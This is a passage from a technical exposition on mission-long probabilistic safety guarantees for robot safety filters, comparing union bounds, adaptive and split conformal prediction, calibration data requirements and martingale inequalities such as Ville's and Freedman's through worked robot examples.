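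Suppose instead that in one mission out of 100, the robot spends the whole mission carrying a crate much heavier than any in the training data. Every step of that mission is a miss, and the other 99 missions have none. The miss probability at any given step is again 1%, but a mission now has a 99% chance of containing no miss, however long it lasts. With a 1% miss probability at each step, this chance can't exceed 99%, because the first step alone has a 1% chance of being a miss.

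The table gives the probability of no miss for the two examples and for independent misses, all with a 1% miss rate per step.

| Steps | Time | Flat spot (union bound) | Independent misses | Heavy crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 5 s | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 10 s | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 10 min | 0% | about 10^−26 | 99% |

Any value between the two extremes is also possible. If a company sends flat-wheeled robots on some missions and robots that may carry crates on the others, the miss rate stays at 1%, but the mission probability depends on the proportion of each.

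These cases differ in the probability of a miss at each step, given that none has happened yet. For the flat wheel, this probability is 1/100 at the first step, 1/99 at the second, and rises to 1 at the hundredth. For the crate, it is 1/100 at the first step and zero afterward, because a robot that completes one step without a miss is not carrying the crate. For independent misses, it stays at 1/100. The average miss rate does not determine this probability. The product bound requires only that it be at most α at every step, which is a weaker condition than a guarantee for every state and history.

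With γ = 0.9, the flat wheel can be much safer than the crate, because its misses come ten seconds apart. If the shortfalls in between are zero, the robot with the flat wheel survives any miss that exceeds the margin by less than 9 cm, however long the mission lasts. But the union bound guarantees nothing after ten seconds.

### A rate that holds as a frequency over time

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, adjusts its working miss rate a(t) by a simple rule:

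a(t+1) = a(t) + η(α − m(t))

Here m(t) is 1 if step t was a miss and 0 if it was not, and η is a step size that the designer chooses. The margin at step t is the quantile of the past errors that corresponds to a(t). If a(t) falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so a(t) must rise. If a(t) exceeds 1, the margin is so low that a miss is certain, so a(t) must fall. The working rate therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the update rule over T steps gives

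number of misses = αT + (a(1) − a(T+1))/η

Since a(T+1) is bounded, so is the last term, and the fraction of steps that are misses approaches α as T grows. With α = 0.01, a(1) = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a mission of 6,000 steps has between 41 and 61 misses.

This result holds for every sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses. But it does not give the probability of a mission without misses, and for these settings it shows that every mission has at least one miss. Reducing α does not solve the problem. Even with α = 1.7 × 10^−6, the formula allows one miss in 6,000 steps, because the method reacts to misses and so cannot rule out the first one.

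The total also does not show how the misses are distributed over the mission. With the settings above, a single miss at the start lowers the working rate from 0.01 to about −0.04, and each covered step raises it by 0.0005. The margin is then infinite for about 80 steps, or 8 seconds, during which the filter has no admissible input and the robot needs some other way to stay safe. During a long calm period, the working rate climbs and the margin shrinks, so the robot has the least protection when conditions suddenly get worse.

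Some papers that use adaptive margins nevertheless claim a per-step probability. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) claims that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* claims that its barrier constraint holds with the same probability. The frequency result alone does not support these claims. If a miss always occurs at every hundredth step and at no other, the long-run miss frequency is 1%, but the probability of a miss at step 100 is 100%. A per-step probability requires an additional assumption, such as exchangeability, and even then only the union bound would follow for the mission.

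### What recent adaptive filters guarantee

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, argue that strict invariance is often unattainable when the dynamics are unknown and changing. They instead limit the long-run fraction of steps spent outside the safe set and the average cost of those steps. Their filter requires the predicted barrier value to be at least the margin, which is the barrier condition with γ = 0, so the state can be outside the safe set only after a miss. The fraction of unsafe steps is therefore at most the fraction of misses.

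Standard adaptive conformal inference treats a near miss and a serious accident alike. Wu and colleagues replace m(t) in the update with m(t)(1 + βc), where c is a cost between 0 and 1 for leaving the set and β sets how heavily that cost counts. A miss that takes the system outside the set then lowers the working rate further, in proportion to c. The long-run average of m(t)(1 + βc) is α, so the average cost is at most α/β. In their simulations, the task rewarded the system for leaving the safe set. With α = 0.01 on MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the system spent 0.89% of its steps outside the set under the standard method and 0.30% under the new one. Both figures meet the 1% target, but they mean about 89 and 30 unsafe steps in a run of 10,000.

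Their proof also relies on an assumption from worst-case control. When the working rate falls below zero, the algorithm sets the margin to M, an upper limit on the prediction error, and the proof assumes that some input satisfies the filter even then. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming the system has a fallback, such as emergency braking, that works under worst-case uncertainty. But if M is known and such an input always exists, a filter could keep the system in the set by using M at every step, so the safety comes from the fallback and the adaptive margin improves performance.

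*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes its guarantee as soft. Its filter uses a lower bound on a learned safety value to decide when to switch to the backup controller. The theorem states that, in the long run, this bound is correct on at least a fraction 1 − α of the steps. The theorem does not establish that the learned value is accurate or that the backup controller is safe.

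In a simulated driving task with obstacles and randomly disturbed speed and steering, the adaptive filter averaged 2.4 unsafe steps in runs of about 612 steps, compared with 3.4 in 599 for a fixed threshold. The difference was larger in a harder task with camera images and 1,000-step runs. With α = 0.1, the adaptive filter had 19.9 unsafe steps and the fixed threshold had 140.1, although the adaptive filter reached fewer goals (0.80 per run, compared with 1.16). These counts use the learned safety value, so they are not collision counts.

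Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, directly adjust the barrier condition for a robot moving among pedestrians. They add a variable that tightens the condition when predictions turn out too optimistic and loosens it when they turn out too cautious. The loss driving this adjustment measures the gap between the condition the filter enforced and the one the pedestrians' true movements required. The method bounds the average loss over time for any sequence of predictions and movements, but they note that this does not guarantee collision avoidance.

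Huriot and Sibai tested the method by adding a virtual robot to recorded videos of pedestrians at Stanford University. In one scene, with a target average loss of zero, the average loss was 0.008 and the robot was in collision in 4 video frames. With targets of −0.2 and −0.4, which made the condition stricter than necessary on average, there were no collisions. Without any adjustment there were 14 collision frames, and there were still 13 when the robot was given the pedestrians' movements in advance. The filter chose a safe velocity, which a second controller tracked imperfectly, so part of the error arose after the filter's decision.

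## One calibration set for the whole mission

The flat wheel and the heavy crate show the two extremes of how misses can depend on each other. A split conformal margin also makes misses at different steps dependent, even when the errors are independent, because the engineers compute it once, from n calibration scores, and the robot uses it at every step. If the calibration trials happened to produce small errors, the margin is too small for the whole mission. When errors are exchangeable from step to step, there is an exact formula for the probability of a mission without a miss.

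### The exact probability of a mission without a miss

Suppose first that the margin is the largest of the n calibration scores. Put these scores and the T scores from the mission into one list. The mission has no miss exactly when the largest number in the list is a calibration score. If all n+T scores are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest, so

P(no miss in T steps) = n/(n+T)

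With 99 calibration scores and a mission of 100 steps, this is 99/199, or just under 50%.

In general the margin is the b-th smallest score, with b = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. For n = 999 and α = 0.01, b is 990, so the margin is the tenth largest score. The mission has no miss exactly when the ten largest numbers in the combined list all come from calibration. The largest does so with probability n/(n+T). If it does, n−1 calibration scores remain among n+T−1 numbers, so the second largest also comes from calibration with probability (n−1)/(n+T−1). Continuing down to the tenth largest and multiplying gives

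P(no miss in T steps) = n/(n+T) × (n−1)/(n−1+T) × … × b/(b+T)

This is the product of j/(j+T) over all whole numbers j from b to n. It follows from a more general result in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023), which gives the probability of every possible number of misses in a batch of new cases. If no two scores are equal, these probabilities depend only on n, α and the batch size, not on the error distribution.

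Marques proves it one step at a time, which shows how the steps depend on each other. If k of the first m steps were covered, the next step is covered with probability (b+k)/(n+m+1). With n = 999, the chance of a miss is 1% at the first step. After 1,000 steps without a miss it is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, and after 6,000 it is 0.14%. The chance falls because a long run without misses is evidence that the margin was generous to begin with, not because the robot becomes safer as it drives. A miss is evidence that the margin was tight. With n = 99, a miss at the first step raises the chance of a miss at the second from 1% to about 2%.

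The table compares the exact result with the union bound and with independent misses, all for α = 0.01.

| Steps | Time | Union bound | Independent misses | Exact, n = 999 | Exact, n = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 90% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 10 s | 0% | 36.6% | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 0% | 0.004% | 0.095% | 9.0% |
| 6,000 | 10 min | 0% | about 10^−26 | about 3 × 10^−9 | 1.6% |

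Oddly, the smaller calibration set gives the better figures. Both margins have a miss rate of exactly 1% at every step, so both average one miss per 100 steps. With 99 scores, the margin varies more from one calibration to the next, so the misses are more concentrated in missions with a small margin, and more missions have none.

### One robot and the average over many calibrations

The exact formula averages over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, but they draw only one, which fixes the robot's margin. Let C be the true coverage of that margin, the fraction of all possible errors that do not exceed the margin. If the errors are independent, this robot completes T steps without a miss with probability C^T.

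The engineers don't know C, but they do know how it varies between calibrations. Replace each calibration score by its percentile in the true error distribution. The percentiles are n independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and C is the b-th smallest of them. The b-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters b and n+1−b, whose density is proportional to

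c^(b−1) (1−c)^(n−b)

The Beta distribution has mean b/(n+1), the marginal coverage. Averaging C^T over this distribution gives back the exact formula. Marques shows that in an endless run, the robot's fraction of covered steps would approach C. Hulsman (2022) proves in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that when scores can tie, C is at least as likely to exceed any given level as the Beta distribution implies.

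Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, calculate how often calibration leaves true coverage well below the target. With 30 scores and a 90% target, true coverage falls below 85% in about 15% of calibrations and below 80% in about 4%.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the true miss rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. One robot in twenty has a miss rate below 0.54%, and one in twenty has a rate above 1.57%. This small spread has a large effect over 100 steps. The first kind of robot has at least a 58% chance of no miss, and the second has at most a 21% chance. The engineers followed the same procedure for both, so they can make the same 99% claim about each.

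With n = 99, the margin is the largest score and C^99 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of a 100-step mission without a miss is C^100, which has nearly the same distribution. The engineers' robot could therefore have a 5% chance of completing the mission without a miss, a 95% chance, or anything in between, all about equally likely.

A single robot's probability of surviving without a miss decays exponentially, as under the product bound. The average over calibrations decays more slowly, because the robots that survive many steps are mostly those with unusually large margins. With n = 99, the average falls to a half after 99 steps, a quarter after 297 and a tenth after 891. For long missions, doubling the length roughly halves the average.

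The average can therefore describe individual robots poorly. In the ten-minute mission with n = 99, the average probability of no miss is 1.6%, yet about 93% of calibrations leave the robot with a probability below 1%, and the median is below 10^−18. Most of the average comes from a few lucky calibrations. About one in 90 gives the robot a better than even chance of no miss. If a company calibrates once and installs the same margin in its whole fleet, every robot has the same C, so averaging over the fleet does not remove the effect of that one random calibration.

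By Jensen's inequality, the mean of C^T is at least the T-th power of the mean of C. So if errors are exchangeable, the product bound (1 − α)^T holds for a fixed conformal margin on average over calibration sets, even though the margin does not meet the strict condition that the bound usually requires.

### How much calibration data a mission needs

A dependence that lifts the probability of no miss in 100 steps from zero to 50% might be expected to reduce the amount of data needed for a safe mission. It hardly does. Suppose the engineers want a mission risk of δ = 1% over 6,000 steps, and count every miss as an exit. The cheapest option is to use the largest calibration score as the margin. Setting n/(n+T) equal to 1 − δ gives

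n = T(1 − δ)/δ = 6,000 × 99 = 594,000

Under the union bound, with α = 1/600,000, the figure is 599,999, so the exact formula saves 1%.

The union bound adds up the expected number of misses, so it overstates the risk only by counting missions with two or more misses more than once. With 594,000 scores, the expected number of misses is 0.0101 per mission and the probability of at least one is 0.0100. Misses are so rare that two hardly ever occur in the same mission, so the dependence between them barely changes the risk. At a permitted mission risk of one half, the exact formula needs 6,000 scores and the union bound needs 11,999, but few people would accept that risk in a robot.

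The 594,000 scores guarantee a 1% risk only on average over calibrations. The true risk for one robot is 1 − C^6000, which exceeds 1% in about 37% of calibrations and 3% in about 5%. Engineers who want confidence in the particular robot they have built need a tolerance region, which Hulsman defines as a prediction set that contains at least a stated proportion of cases, with a stated probability over the calibration data. Statisticians have been constructing such regions from ranked data since the 1940s. To have 95% confidence that this robot's mission risk is at most 1%, the engineers need about 1.8 million scores.

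The same Beta distribution gives the calibration size for other targets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses it to choose how many runs to record when estimating the set of states a system can reach. Marques tabulates the sizes needed to keep true coverage close to its nominal value. Keeping it within one percentage point of a nominal 95%, with 95% probability, takes 1,806 scores. That is a reasonable number for isolated predictions, but it is little help for a robot that must avoid a miss thousands of times in a row. *Batch Predictive Inference* (2024) addresses the general problem of covering several new cases together, and notes that direct extensions of split and full conformal prediction are useful only in a small range of settings.

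A test robot that records ten scores a second would collect 594,000 in 16.5 hours and 1.8 million in about 50 hours, and both are feasible test programmes. The margin need not be large either. If the shortfalls are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.43 cm, as in the earlier example, the largest of 594,000 is typically about 2 cm, and the robot would settle 20 cm from the wall instead of 10. But the scores in the formula must be exchangeable, and consecutive steps of a long test drive usually aren't exchangeable with the steps of a new mission.

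### Aircraft targets and the limits of testing

A 1% risk in ten minutes is about 6% in an hour. For aircraft systems, the older European advisory text *AMJ25.1309 Change15* sets a far stricter target. It allows a total risk of 10^−7 per flight hour, divided equally among the failure conditions that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Each condition is allowed at most 10^−9 per flight hour, which implies about a hundred conditions. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also relates the permitted probability of a failure to its severity, expressed as an average per flight hour. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

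Suppose the running example had to meet the figure of 10^−9 per hour. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the exact formula requires 3.6 × 10^13 calibration scores. One robot collecting ten scores a second would need a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The classic version of this argument, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concerns flight software. It treats a program as a black box that receives ten inputs a second and fails on each with a fixed probability p. The probability of surviving a mission then follows the same power law as in the product bound. For a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission, p must be about 2.8 × 10^−15. The mean time to failure is then 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would still expect to wait 114 years to see one failure,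 and one failure would give a very imprecise estimate.

The conformal ranking argument requires practically the same amount of data, because both methods depend on observing enough cases for rare events to occur. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

Butler and Finelli also examine ways around the problem. Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs rarely, such as once a day. A flight controller needs ten or more inputs a second, and checking each answer often takes longer than computing it. Redundancy looks more promising. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. An engineer might similarly give a robot two safety filters with separately trained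 models and multiply their miss rates.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and testing cannot establish this at the level required. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be about 10^−10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^−7, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Two learned models of the same robot, fitted to similar data, seem at least as likely as those programs to fail in the same situations, for example on a kind of floor that neither has seen.

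According to Butler and Finelli, engineers can either accept a weaker reliability target or give up on demonstrating the target by experiment. A weaker target is reasonable for a warehouse robot that may bump into a wall. The second option means relying on knowledge that doesn't come from counting failures, such as a physical limit on how far a wheel can slip in a tenth of a second. Many misses are harmless, so engineers who knew something about the size of a filter's errors could also meet a strict limit on exits with far fewer scores.

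### When the errors are not exchangeable across steps

Every figure from the exact formula assumes that all n+T scores are exchangeable. The per-step guarantee at step 500 only requires that step's score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, but the mission formula also requires the mission's scores to be exchangeable with each other. This assumption can fail in a running robot because consecutive steps share the same patch of floor, load and battery charge, and because the filter influences the errors, as described earlier.

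Ramos and colleagues distinguish two ways the Beta distribution can fail to describe the true coverage. One is a change in conditions between calibration and mission, which alters the coverage of each margin. For example, if a wet floor doubles the miss rate of every margin, then with n = 999 and α = 0.01 the average probability of no miss in 100 steps drops from 38% to about 16%. The other is dependence among the calibration scores, which changes how the margin varies between calibrations. In both cases, they bound the loss of average coverage by a distance between the true distribution of C and the Beta distribution.

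Dependent calibration scores are easy to produce by accident, because the obvious way to collect 999 scores is to drive the robot for 100 seconds. An experiment by Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues suggests how much harm the dependence can do. Their method uses independent calibration states drawn from the system's invariant measure. In their test system, an angle advances by a fixed amount at each step, and a second variable shrinks by 5%, receives a little noise, and gets a kick of size 3 whenever the angle lies in an arc covering 2.2% of the circle. The learned model is linear, so it cannot represent the arc. They calibrated a margin for 97.5% coverage in four ways and tested each on runs that start from the invariant measure.

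| Calibration data | Average coverage | Standard deviation between repetitions | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states from the invariant measure | 97.5% | 0.2 points | 0.125 |
| Independent states away from the kicks | 95.4% | 0.2 points | 0.020 |
| Consecutive steps of a settled run | 92.5% | 7.1 points | 0.813 |
| Consecutive steps of a short run from an unusual start | 81.5% | 13.7 points | 0.017 |

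Calibrating on consecutive steps of a settled run gave lower and much more variable coverage than calibrating on independent states from the wrong distribution, even though the settled run's steps come from the right one. This is probably because a stretch of consecutive steps may contain several kicks or none, so the margin is sometimes very large and sometimes far too small.

Even with independent states from the invariant measure, Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues have only the union bound for the probability of a miss over several steps. Their test system shows how much this can matter. A kick of 3 is 24 times the average margin, so in effect every kick is a miss. The angle advances by about 0.618 of a full turn per step, so it returns to the arc where kicks occur after 21, 34 or 55 steps and never later. Every mission of 55 steps or more therefore contains at least one miss, even though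 the coverage at each step is correct, much as with the flat wheel. If misses were independent at a rate of 2.5%, a quarter of 55-step missions would contain none.

Their test of several steps together is much shorter. Over five steps, the union bound guarantees 87.5%, and the measured coverage was 89.1%.

The method also requires samples from the invariant measure. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues show that this measure exists under fairly mild conditions, but a formula for it is available only for certain classes of system. In their experiment, they approximated it by simulating a long run and discarding the beginning. They leave open how errors in this approximation affect coverage, and what happens while a system is still settling. The settling phase is short in the running example, where a robot that starts 50 cm from the wall and has no shortfalls comes within 1 cm of its settling distance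 in about 35 steps. But a robot that drives to a different destination on each mission may never settle.

The largest gap for safety filters is that changing the margin also changes the feedback policy. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues point out that such a change can invalidate an earlier calibration. If engineers calibrate with a 1 cm margin, they collect most of their scores with the robot about 10 cm from the wall. If those scores then require a 2 cm margin, the robot will spend the mission about 20 cm from the wall, perhaps on a different strip of floor, and the recorded scores may no longer describe its errors.

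## Martingale bounds on leaving the safe set

Counting misses ignores their size. A robot 50 cm from the wall that exceeds its margin by 2 mm counts the same as one 1 cm from the wall that exceeds it by 20 cm. Martingale bounds instead use the average and spread of the errors to limit the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in the mission, without multiplying or adding per-step probabilities.

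### Averages given the past

After t steps, the robot's path, commands and errors so far are fixed, but the next barrier value is still uncertain. The conditional expectation E[h(t+1) | past] is the average of that value over the possible outcomes of the next step, given this particular past. It can be lower after a slip on a wet patch than after a minute on dry floor.

A martingale is a random sequence whose next value, on average given the past, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a supermartingale, the next value is on average at most the present one. A c-martingale may rise by up to c per step on average. In safety problems the c-martingale is usually −h, so the barrier value h may fall by up to c per step on average.

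Cosner and colleagues work with two conditions on the barrier value:

E[h(t+1) | past] ≥ γ h(t)  (the barrier condition on average)

E[h(t+1) | past] ≥ h(t) − c  (the c-martingale condition)

A filter that enforces either condition needs a margin only for the average shortfall. In the running example the shortfall averaged zero and had a 99% point of 1 cm, so the filter could drop the margin. Any single step may then violate the condition. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, show for continuous time that a condition of this kind makes a noisy system safe only with some probability, contrary to an earlier claim that it does so with certainty.

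### Ville's inequality

The standard way to get a mission probability from these conditions is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let W be a supermartingale that is never negative. For any level λ > 0,

P(W ever exceeds λ) ≤ E[W(0)] / λ

A gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only at fair or worse odds has at most a 1% chance of ever holding more than £100. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on first holding more than £100. Stopping early cannot make such a game profitable on average, so the gambler's expected final holding is at most £1. Since the holding is never negative, a more than 1% chance of finishing with over £100 would push that expected holding above £1.

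To use this for safety, we need a quantity that is never negative, does not rise on average, and becomes large when the robot leaves the safe set. Suppose the barrier function has a ceiling B, so that h(x) ≤ B everywhere, and take

W(t) = B/γ^T − h(t)/γ^t

This is never negative during the mission, because h(t) ≤ B and γ^T ≤ γ^t. It does not rise on average either: the barrier value may shrink by a factor γ, but the next step divides it by one more γ, which cancels the loss. If the robot exits at step t, then h(t) is negative and W(t) exceeds B/γ^T. Ville's inequality with that level gives

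P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − γ^T h(0)/B

For the c-martingale condition, the quantity W(t) = B − h(t) + (T − t)c works in the same way. Its last term starts at Tc and falls by c at each step, which pays for the permitted fall in h. The result is

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − (h(0) − cT)/B

Both bounds start from h(0)/B, the robot's initial distance as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. In the c-martingale case, the guarantee falls to zero after h(0)/c steps. In the other case, it shrinks by a factor γ at every step, which is very fast for the retention factors that suit a filter with a margin. For a robot 50 cm from a wall in a space where h cannot exceed 1 m, with γ = 0.9, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 83% after one second and 99% after four.

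A comparison by Mestres and colleagues shows that a condition on averages can give almost no safety guarantee when the retention factor is small. In their simulated corridor test, described earlier, a filter that enforces the barrier condition on average found admissible inputs at noise settings up to 0.25, the highest of any method, compared with 0.16 for their Cantelli condition. But it missed the safety target that the other methods met. The retention factor was 0.01, and the robot started in the middle of the corridor, where h is at its maximum. Ville's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within 20 steps is then 1 − 10^−40, which is too close to 1 to be useful. With γ = 0.99 the bound would have been 18%, but the filter would have had to keep the robot much closer to the middle.

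Ville's bound also requires the barrier function to have a ceiling B, which the distance to an obstacle lacks in open space. Engineers can cap the function, for example by using the smaller of h and 10 cm, but then errors that raise the distance above 10 cm no longer offset those that lower it. In the running example with normally distributed shortfalls, a robot at its settling distance of 10 cm has an average next distance of 10 cm, but the average capped distance is 0.17 cm lower. The capped function satisfies the c-martingale condition with c = 0.17 cm, and for a robot starting at 10 cm the bound guarantees nothing after six seconds.

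### Freedman's inequality

Cosner and colleagues remove the ceiling by replacing Ville's inequality with one that David Freedman published in 1975. Let r(t) be the downward surprise at step t, the conditional average of h(t) minus its actual value. In place of the ceiling, they assume two limits that hold at every step, whatever has happened before:

- the downward surprise r(t) is at most Δ;
- the variance of the next barrier value, given the past, is at most σ².

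Write a = γ^T h(0)/Δ under the barrier condition on average, or a = (h(0) − cT)/Δ under the c-martingale condition, and v = σ²T/Δ². Then, as long as a is not negative,

P(exit within T steps) ≤ (v/(a+v))^(a+v) · e^a

Here a is the number of surprises of the largest possible size the robot can absorb, after allowing for the decay of h, and v is the mission's total variance in units of Δ². The proof for the barrier condition follows.

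1. The condition gives h(t) ≥ γh(t−1) − r(t). Applying it repeatedly back to the start gives h(t) ≥ γ^t h(0) − [r(t) + γr(t−1) + … + γ^(t−1) r(1)].
2. An exit at step t therefore requires the sum in square brackets to exceed γ^t h(0). Multiply both sides by γ^(T−t). The left side becomes M(t) = γ^(T−1) r(1) + … + γ^(T−t) r(t), and the threshold becomes γ^T h(0), which is the same for every t.
3. A surprise has an average of zero given the past, so M is a martingale that starts at zero. No step raises it by more than Δ, and the variances of its steps add up to at most σ²T.
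4. M can be negative, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly. But for a random quantity X that has mean zero and never exceeds 1, and any θ > 0, the average of e^(θX) is at most exp((e^θ − 1 − θ) Var X). It follows that exp(θM(t)/Δ − (e^θ − 1 − θ)V(t)), where V(t) is the variance accumulated so far in units of Δ², is a supermartingale. It is never negative and starts at 1.
5. If M(t) reaches γ^T h(0), this exponential is at least exp(θa − (e^θ − 1 − θ)v). Ville's argument then limits the probability of an exit to exp((e^θ − 1 − θ)v − θa).
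6. The choice θ = ln(1 + a/v) makes this limit as small as possible and gives the formula.

Freedman's inequality comes from applying Ville's argument to an exponential of the summed differences between h and its conditional expectation at each step. An exponential is never negative, so h no longer needs an upper bound.

Cosner and colleagues obtain M from Doob's decomposition, which splits a random process into a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The split keeps a filter's large but predictable moves from weakening the bound. For example, a robot that swerves away from an obstacle changes h a lot in one step, and without the split this safe move would add to the variance.

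The errors need not be independent, and their distribution may change during the mission, but the limits and the condition on the average must hold after every possible history. In this respect they are as strict as the product bound's requirement on the miss rate. A wet floor that raises the average shortfall breaks the guarantee unless the filter's margin already allows for it.

Worst-case control also requires a limit like Δ, but the martingale bound uses it more effectively by accounting for how rarely large surprises occur. Cosner and colleagues show that if a disturbance of size at most d is added to the next state, and h changes with the state at a rate of at most L, then one can take Δ = 2Ld and σ = Ld. The factor of 2 arises because the average of h can itself lie up to Ld above its undisturbed value. The variance limit follows from Popoviciu's inequality, by which a quantity confined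 to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

### Four ways to bound one walk

Suppose a vehicle is 5 m from a wall, and its filter has a retention factor of 1 and no margin. The shortfalls average zero given the past, have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and never exceed 1 m. The vehicle's distance from the wall then follows a driftless random walk with h(0) = 5, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 1. What is the probability that the vehicle hits the wall within 100 steps?

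The crudest method bounds the probability of being past the wall at each step separately and adds the bounds. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability at step t is at most 0.01t/(0.01t + 25), which is 3.8% at step 100. Over 100 steps these bounds sum to about 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Ville's inequality requires an upper limit, B. If the vehicle stops for good on reaching 10 m, then B = 10 and the probability of leaving the safe set is at most 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

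Kolmogorov's inequality requires only the variance. It applies the stopping argument to the squared displacement, whose average after T steps is at most σ²T. The probability of moving h(0) = 5 m or more from the start at any point in those T steps is therefore at most σ²T/h(0)², which is 0.04 for 100 steps.

Freedman's inequality has a = 5 and v = 1, so the bound is (1/6)^6 e^5, or about 0.003.

The table extends the comparison to longer missions. The last row gives the approximate true probability if every error is small, which makes the walk close to Brownian motion.

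| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Cantelli bounds | none (2.0) | none | none |
| Ville, stopping at 10 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kolmogorov | 0.04 | 0.4 | none |
| Freedman | 0.003 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| True value for small errors | 6 × 10^−7 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

At 100 steps, Freedman's bound is several thousand times larger than the probability in the last row, but that row is for only one kind of error. Suppose instead that the vehicle drifts 1 cm away from the wall on most steps and slips 1 m towards it about once in 101 steps. The average, the variance and the largest surprise are unchanged. The vehicle now reaches the far side of the wall if it slips six times in 100 steps, which has probability 0.0005. No bound that depends only on the average, the variance and the largest surprise can be lower than this, so Freedman's bound is at most about six times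 larger than it has to be.

The bound rises gradually with Δ. If the largest surprise is 2 m instead of 1 m, the 100-step bound becomes 1.7%. If a single slip can cover the whole 5 m, it becomes 9%, and Kolmogorov's inequality gives a tighter bound of 4%. The variance matters more. Engineers who know only that the disturbance is at most 0.5 m would get Δ = 1 m and σ = 0.5 m from the recipe above, and the 100-step bound would be 63% instead of 0.3%. A useful variance therefore has to come from measurements or from physical knowledge about typical errors.

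### The time scale of a driftless walk

A driftless walk typically moves σ√T in T steps, so it becomes likely to hit the wall after about (h(0)/σ)² steps, when this distance is comparable to h(0). For the vehicle this is 2,500 steps, or a little over four minutes at ten steps a second. By then, Freedman's bound on the probability of a hit is 63%, and the true probability is 32% when the errors are small.

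Martingale bounds can't guarantee the safety of a driftless system beyond this time scale, because the actual risk becomes substantial, but they are useful well below it. For a mission risk of 1%, Freedman's inequality allows the vehicle 146 steps, or about 15 seconds. For a ten-minute mission at the same risk, the vehicle must start 25 m from the wall. The required distance grows roughly with the square root of the mission length, so a mission 41 times longer needs five times the distance. In worst-case control, it would grow in proportion to the mission length, since the largest surprise could occur at every step.

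Freedman's inequality is strongest when an exit is unlikely, and over long missions it is no longer the best choice. Ville's bound stays at 0.5 for any number of steps, because the vehicle either hits the wall or stops at 10 m, and in a fair game it is equally likely to do either first. Freedman's bound passes 0.5 after about 1,640 steps. A one-sided version of Kolmogorov's inequality, σ²T/(σ²T + h(0)²), gives 0.29 at 1,000 steps and 0.80 at 10,000, both lower than Freedman's bounds.

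Cosner and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for their bound to be at least as good as Ville's. With λ standing for γ^T h(0) or h(0) − cT, it requires

λΔ ≥ σ²T  and  λ ≤ B − 2.59Δ

The first inequality limits the mission's total variance, and the second keeps the start away from the ceiling. Because Freedman's bound grows with σ², the proof replaces σ²T with its largest permitted value, λΔ, which simplifies the bound to e^(−0.386λ/Δ). This curve lies on or below the straight line 1 − λ/B throughout the permitted range, because it starts at the same point, bends upwards, and is no higher at the far end. The number 0.386 is 2 ln 2 − 1, and 2.59 is its reciprocal.

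For the vehicle, the condition holds at 100 steps, where λΔ is 5 and σ²T is 1. At 1,000 steps, σ²T is 10 and the condition fails, but Freedman's bound of 0.34 is still lower than Ville's 0.5. Cosner and colleagues plot both bounds for the same ceiling, largest surprise and mission length of 100 steps, and conclude that their condition is conservative.

### A walking robot

The main test is a simulated two-legged robot that walks around a circular obstacle. The model is an inverted pendulum whose centre of mass stays at a constant height. The filter chooses where to put each foot, three times a second, and random pushes disturb the robot's position and velocity. The barrier value is the distance from the robot to the edge of the obstacle. This distance has no upper bound, so Ville's bound does not apply.

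The filter must enforce the barrier condition on the average next distance, and distance from a circle is awkward for the optimisation. Cosner and colleagues therefore replace the circle with its tangent line on the robot's side. The distance to this line is never greater than the distance to the circle, so the replacement can only make the filter more conservative.

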